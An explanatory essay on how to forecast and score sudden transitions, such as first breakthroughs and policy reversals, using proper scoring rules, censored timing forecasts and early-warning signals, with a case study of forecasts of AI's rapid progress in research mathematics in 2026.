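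These findings apply most directly to forecasts of how society will react to AI. Predicting no change would have worked well for AI 2027's survey measure of public attention, but for AI benchmarks, extending the trend is harder to beat. A scenario's author should name a simple rule for comparison for each indicator in advance, so that a grader can't choose the one that is easiest or hardest to beat after seeing the results.

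## Why are sudden changes so hard to predict and to score?

Extending the current trend does not help predict a first breakthrough or a government's overnight reversal of policy, because there is no trend to extend. These are transition events, which are discrete changes of state rather than gradual movements in a quantity. Examples include the vote in *AI 2027* and the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Transition events determine which branch of a scenario tree the world takes, but each is so rare that a grader can hardly tell a good forecaster from someone who always predicts that nothing will happen.

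### When "never" gets an excellent score

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month. Someone who always forecasts 0% gets a Brier score of 1 in the months when it happens and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.01. That is much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though the forecaster would miss every event.

When events are rare, a skilled forecaster can score only slightly better than someone who always gives the base rate. Suppose ten events occur over 1,000 months. Rosa gives a 20% chance to each of 25 months, which contain five of the events, and about 0.5% to each of the other 975, which contain the other five. She is perfectly calibrated and has narrowed half the events down to 25 months, yet her Brier score is 0.009, compared with 0.0099 for someone who always says 1%. With a gap that small, a grader would need about 5,600 months of forecasts, or more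 than 460 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting her advantage.

The log score separates them better. Rosa averages −0.044, the person who always says 1% averages −0.056, and the person who always says 0% gets minus infinity as soon as one event occurs.

A single question about a rare event is even less informative. On Metaculus, 73 people answered a question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, which had a deadline of July 2025. Six of the seven problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, were still unsolved. The combined forecast was 1%, and no AI met the deadline, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.0001. A forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025. Neither score shows who better understood what AI was about to do in mathematics.

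### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasters only by whether they foresaw disasters, and ignoring the uneventful months, rewards people who always predict calamity. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with two cases. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, journalists celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, though Italy's supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

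The reason is easy to see for a yes-or-no event. If a grader scores a forecast only when the disaster happens, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p has an expected penalty of

q(1 − p)².

A grader who scores only the changes that happened leaves out the Brier score's penalty for a high forecast when nothing happens. Without that penalty, the score is not proper, because it is lowest at p = 1 whatever the forecaster believes.

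Lerch and colleagues showed the same effect for quantities by simulating 10,000 outcomes. A "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known about each outcome in advance. An "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run average. An "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5 to its forecasts, a huge exaggeration when only 5% of outcomes exceed 1.64.

| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
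|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster scored by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. It still scored best on those outcomes when the forecasts were full probability distributions, under both the CRPS and the log score. When the perfect forecaster's information left little uncertainty, the rankings were correct even on the extreme cases. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when outcomes are hard to predict, as transition events usually are.

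A grader who cares most about extremes can use a **threshold-weighted** score instead. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, so the grader can decide beforehand to count only the high thresholds and apply them to every case, including those in which nothing unusual happened. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 on this measure and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. The unconditional forecaster scored 0.019, so exaggeration led to a much worse score, but extra knowledge improved the score very little. In their tests, weighted scores were generally no more reliable than ordinary ones for identifying the better of two forecasters.

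Graders can also group cases by forecast without biasing the results. For example, they can collect every occasion on which someone gave a breakthrough more than a 20% chance and count how many breakthroughs followed. Grouping by outcome causes problems, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that even reporting results separately for extreme and ordinary outcomes introduces a bias.

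### Scoring an event that has not happened yet

Most forecasts of AI transitions are about when an event will happen, and many of these events have not happened yet. A convenient way to express such a forecast is a yearly hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance that the event happens in year four is (1 − h)³h, because three years must first pass without it. The chance that it has not happened by the end of year four is (1 − h)⁴.

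| Yearly hazard | Chance that it comes in year four | Log score if it does | Chance of no event in four years | Log score if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | −2.62 | 65.6% | −0.42 |
| 30% | 10.3% | −2.27 | 24.0% | −1.43 |

If the event comes in year four, the forecaster with the 30% hazard gave that outcome 1.4 times as much probability as the forecaster with the 10% hazard. If it has not come by the end of year four, the forecaster with the 10% hazard gave that outcome 2.7 times as much probability as the other. A grader can therefore use the wait as evidence without knowing the eventual date. Statisticians call such an unfinished case censored.

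Leaving out milestones that haven't happened yet would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a forecaster gives dates for ten milestones, and four have happened. Grading only those four selects the milestones that came early, so forecasters who expect everything soon will look good. The right procedure scores each milestone that has happened by the probability the forecaster gave to its date, and each of the others by the probability the forecaster gave to it taking at least this long.

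The CRPS can also score a forecast of when an event will happen if the event hasn't happened yet. The grader adds up the Brier scores for "by the end of 2025", "by the end of 2026" and so on, up to the present. This is a threshold-weighted score that gives later dates no weight, so it is still proper as long as the grader chooses the stopping date without regard to what has happened.

### False alarms and wrong dates

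Planners often need a warning more than a probability. The value of a warning depends on its lead time, the period between the alarm and the event, and on how many alarms are false. Suppose an event happens in 1% of months, and an alarm sounds before 80% of these events but also in 5% of the months with no event. Over 1,000 months, it gives 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so about one in seven is correct. Acting on every alarm is then worthwhile only if the loss prevented by a correct warning is more than about seven times the loss caused by each precaution. That may be too many false alarms to justify closing a school each time, but checking the security of a dangerous AI model could still be well worthwhile.

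The time allowed for an alarm to prove correct also matters. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, random alarms are correct 1% of the time when the event has to follow within a month, and 11% of the time when it can follow within a year. A forecaster who chooses the window afterward can make almost any alarm look correct.

A forecast of the right event at the wrong time can incur a **double penalty**. The term comes from weather forecasting, where a model that puts a storm slightly too far east loses points for the rain it missed and again for the rain it wrongly predicted. The same can happen when a forecast gets a date wrong. Suppose Samir gives an 80% chance to a breakthrough in 2027, 10% to one in 2028 and 10% to none before 2031. Tara says it will never happen, and the breakthrough comes in 2028.

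| Question | Samir's Brier score | Tara's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Will it happen in 2027? | 0.64 | 0 |
| Will it happen in 2028? | 0.81 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1.45** | **1** |
| Will it happen by the end of 2027? | 0.64 | 0 |
| Will it happen by the end of 2028? | 0.01 | 1 |
| Will it happen by the end of 2029? | 0.01 | 1 |
| Will it happen by the end of 2030? | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Total** | **0.67** | **3** |

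Tara scores better than Samir on the questions about separate years, even though she ruled the event out and he was only a year early. Samir scores better on questions with cumulative deadlines. But those questions treat a year too early and a year too late as equally bad, which may not suit a planner. If the event arrives in 2028, preparing for 2027 wastes a year of readiness, but a planner who expected it in 2029 has nothing ready.

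### Why forecasters miss transitions

Better scoring would not make these events much easier to predict. A forecaster who wants to know how often governments nationalize AI companies has no record to work from. Even thirty years without an event would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a yearly chance anywhere from zero to 9.5%, and the two ends of that range imply very different policies.

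Thresholds are another difficulty, because a smooth improvement in one quantity can produce an abrupt change in another. Suppose a proof has 20 steps that must all be right, and errors at different steps are unrelated. Software checks each finished attempt, so an AI can try 100 times and keep any attempt that works.

| Chance of getting a step right | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
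|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 69% |
| 90% | 12% | Over 99.9% |

Someone who tracks only finished proofs sees almost no success and then almost complete success, even though the first column rises by just ten points each time. To predict that jump from the first column, they would need to know how many steps the proof needs and how many attempts the AI will get, but nobody knows the number of steps for an unsolved problem.

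Some sudden changes depend on the decisions of a few people. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies together in mid-2026, a choice that was up to a handful of party leaders. Forecasters can estimate the pressures on such a group, but its members may not have decided yet, in which case no amount of public data would show what they will do.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a disaster would have a 40% chance if nobody forecast it, and every percentage point in a published forecast lowers the chance by half a point because people take precautions. A forecast of 40% then reduces the chance to 20% and looks too high. The only accurate forecast is about 27%, since 40 − 27/2 is about 27. The Brier score is no longer proper here, because the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 32.5%. Overstating the danger makes the disaster less likely and therefore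 easier to predict. Lerch and colleagues note that marketing researchers had used the name "forecaster's dilemma" for this problem twenty years earlier.

### Warnings of war and of tipping points

Sarma and colleagues want governments to build monitoring systems that can detect sudden changes as well as extend trends, because yearly assessments could be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. Researchers who study wars and ecosystems have been trying to detect such changes for much longer.

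Past violence is the best predictor of civil conflict, because countries that have recently been at war often return to it. But it helps little in predicting a first outbreak in a country that has long been peaceful. Mueller and Rauh (2022) call this *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. They used software to summarize more than four million newspaper articles by topic, then trained a statistical model to estimate the risk of conflict from changes in the mix of topics. They found that news coverage contained useful information about these hard cases.

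Because first outbreaks are rare, forecasts of them still produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 peaceful countries have an average 1% chance of conflict in a year, and a model lists the ten at highest risk. Even if that list captures half of all outbreaks, which would be a considerable achievement, on average only one listed country in twenty will have an outbreak that year. Mueller and Rauh argue that early intervention can still be worthwhile because wars cost so much more than prevention. The list is therefore useful to a government that can afford to help all ten countries, but much less useful to a scenario author who has to name one.

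Ecologists have looked for warning signs that don't depend on knowing the cause of a change. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, Scheffer and colleagues (2009) describe how a lake, a climate or another system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point, beyond which it moves to a different state. Each measurement therefore resembles the one before it more closely, and the fluctuations grow.

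A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a fraction a of any disturbance remains at the next measurement, and a new random shock with variance s² arrives each time. The variance of the measurements is

s² / (1 − a²).

If half of each shock's effect remains from one measurement to the next, the variance of the measurements is 1.33 times that of the shocks. If 90% remains, it is 5.3 times. Scheffer and colleagues note that successive measurements became more similar before several abrupt climate changes in the distant past.

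They also acknowledge that the method can give false alarms and miss real transitions. Larger shocks increase the fluctuations of a system nowhere near a tipping point, and a single large shock can push a system over the edge without any slowing beforehand. Much of the historical evidence also comes from records that researchers chose because a transition had occurred. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that changed state purely by chance. Among the runs that did change, the standard warning statistics were raised unusually often, even though no tipping point was approaching. Selecting cases by outcome misleads people who test warning signals just as it misleads people who judge forecasters.

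These signals are unlikely to work well for AI. They require a long series of measurements of a system that keeps returning to roughly the same state. AI capability does not keep returning to one level, and developers replace their models every few months.

### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

The best-documented transition in AI so far is in mathematics, where several groups had made forecasts and proofs are easier to check than most achievements. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and Todd puts their median date at about 2054. Metaculus forecasters were answering a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

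| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of about 2054 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves a famous open problem | 7% by December 2027 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | AI writes a paper fit for a top mathematics journal | About 20% by December 2026 |
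| Metaculus, as of June 2026 | AI independently solves a Millennium Prize problem, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035, with 26.5% before 2030 |

The panel was divided over whether AI would help with a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Many mathematicians were describing such developments as a phase transition (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. On October 6 it published results on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI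 reported full solutions to 63% of them and solutions of special cases for another 27%.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. Bernhard Riemann proposed this hypothesis about the distribution of the prime numbers in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several proof checkers.

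To measure the whole change, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 mentioned most, 32 were solved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. That is a pace of 64 a year, up from less than one. This is better evidence of a transition than the 372 results alone, because OpenAI chose which problems to attempt, while how often papers mention a problem doesn't depend on whether AI can solve it.

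### How wrong were the forecasts?

The survey's median was 28 years too late, but a forecast contains more than its median. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains how earlier rounds of the survey produced such dates. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each response and combined the curves, and both steps require judgment. The curves also give some probability to early dates.

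Assuming a constant yearly hazard makes the forecasts roughly comparable. An even chance by the middle of 2054 then implies about a 5% chance by the end of 2026, and a 60% chance between mid-2025 and the end of 2040 implies about 8%. Todd's 7% covers an extra year, so his figure for 2026 alone must have been lower. Forecasts that seem decades apart therefore all gave what happened a similar probability, below 10%.

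The actual curves may have risen more slowly at first. Aigazine, a news site, reports the panel's probability for 2030 as 20%, whereas a constant hazard would imply 28%. All the forecasts also depended on how fast AI would improve at research mathematics, so their errors are not independent. The reported speed of AI research similarly surprised Lifland and colleagues in November.

The panel's forecast will score well if the specialists who settle the question accept one of the 2026 proofs. A forecast of 60% would then get a Brier score of 0.16, and one of 81% would get 0.04. The question asked only whether AI would help by 2040, so the score wouldn't reflect that the event came 14 years before the deadline. Separate forecasts for 2026, 2028 and 2030 would have shown how much the experts underestimated the speed of progress.

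The Metaculus question has the opposite problem, because it may remain open despite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the AI was arguably not "operating independently", and the rules also require publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Similarly, Cotra thought AI had beaten her forecast "in spirit" by August, but several people told her that AI agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. In both cases the rules require something slower than the breakthrough itself, such as independence, good writing or a journal's approval, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the mathematics and still be scored as right.

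Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of those who expected the change. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right about mathematics and deserves credit. But ranking the two men by this episode would repeat the error that makes extreme forecasters look best. Someone who predicts a breakthrough in every field every year will have predicted each one that occurs, so a fair comparison must also include both men's dated forecasts about other fields.

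### Did the indicators provide a warning?

FrontierMath scores were visibly rising. When the best score on the main set went from 19% to about 40% in 2025, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems rose from 0.23 to 0.67, a factor of 2.8 in eight months. Extending that growth for another nine months gives a score of 68% in September 2026. The actual score was 94%, though the June corrections to the benchmark may explain part of the gap. Even this simple extension would have put the benchmark years ahead of the expert panel's forecast.

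The score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 98% fourteen months later. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes how GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores, like the one for the end of 2025 that Epoch AI checked, did not show how the scores related to new mathematics. A forecast could still be wrong about that effect, just as a climate projection based on accurate emissions could be wrong because of its physics. Todd attributes his own miss partly to misjudging the link between the benchmark and new mathematics. He did not expect FrontierMath to saturate so quickly, and he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

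In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, but explains that few people took the result as proof that AI could do research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. That doubt was reasonable at the time. AI had already done well on benchmarks and professional exams, and anyone who took those high scores as a sign of imminent change had been wrong.

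Under Bayes' rule, such a signal should have moved a cautious forecaster only a little. Suppose someone in late 2025 gave a 5% chance to major breakthroughs within a year. They also put the chance of scores rising quickly at 90% if breakthroughs were going to follow and 40% if they were not. Seeing the scores rise should have lifted their estimate of breakthroughs to only about 11%. A much higher estimate would have required a signal that rarely appears without breakthroughs.

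Tier 4's saturation might have been such a signal, but it came too late. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reported the 98% score, also mentioned that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. A score of 30% or 40% would have come earlier, but no well-known forecast had named a score at which open problems would start to fall. Choosing a threshold now would guarantee a success, because the outcome is already known.

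Small original results were a better warning, because they don't depend on an assumption about how performance on known problems carries over to unknown ones. According to Planned Obsolescence, by mid-August AI agents had settled more than a dozen real open questions within a couple of months, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers had verified. That was about a month before the Navier–Stokes solution and three months before the Riemann proof. Specialists were still unprepared for what followed. In October, the mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' collection of responses, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), that he had thought of one of OpenAI's results as "complete science fiction".

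Epoch AI has since built an indicator of this more direct kind. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that were all still open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, which prevents a company from raising its score by spending more. The problems had no known answers when Epoch AI chose them, so there were none to leak into training data, and each success is a new result. But the benchmark arrived after the transition had started, so it will mainly be useful for tracking what comes next.

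Whether the change was sudden depends on what one measures. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes quick but continuous progress: three years earlier AI could not reliably add two numbers, one year earlier it reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and by September 2026 it was resolving major open questions. The number of solved problems rose much more abruptly, as the example of the 20-step proof would suggest. OpenAI's model succeeded on only 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Because attempts take so little computing, a company can try thousands of problems, and even a low success rate produces hundreds of results. At a success rate of 0.1%, the same number of attempts would have produced about four.

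The release made the jump look sharper because OpenAI published all 372 results on one day, although the model must have found them over a longer period. Outsiders who counted published proofs could not see the results accumulate, and they had no way to predict the release date, which the company chose.

Forecasters looking for the next field to change this way could start with two features of mathematics: each attempt took few resources, and software could check formal proofs without waiting for an expert. Programming largely shares both features. Government policy does not, and neither does drug development, where each candidate has to go through laboratory or clinical tests. A forecaster can turn this into a testable claim by naming a field, an indicator, a threshold, and the yearly chance of such a change before and after the indicator crosses the threshold. If the indicator crosses the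 threshold in ten fields and only two change within the stated time, the eight false alarms count in the score too.
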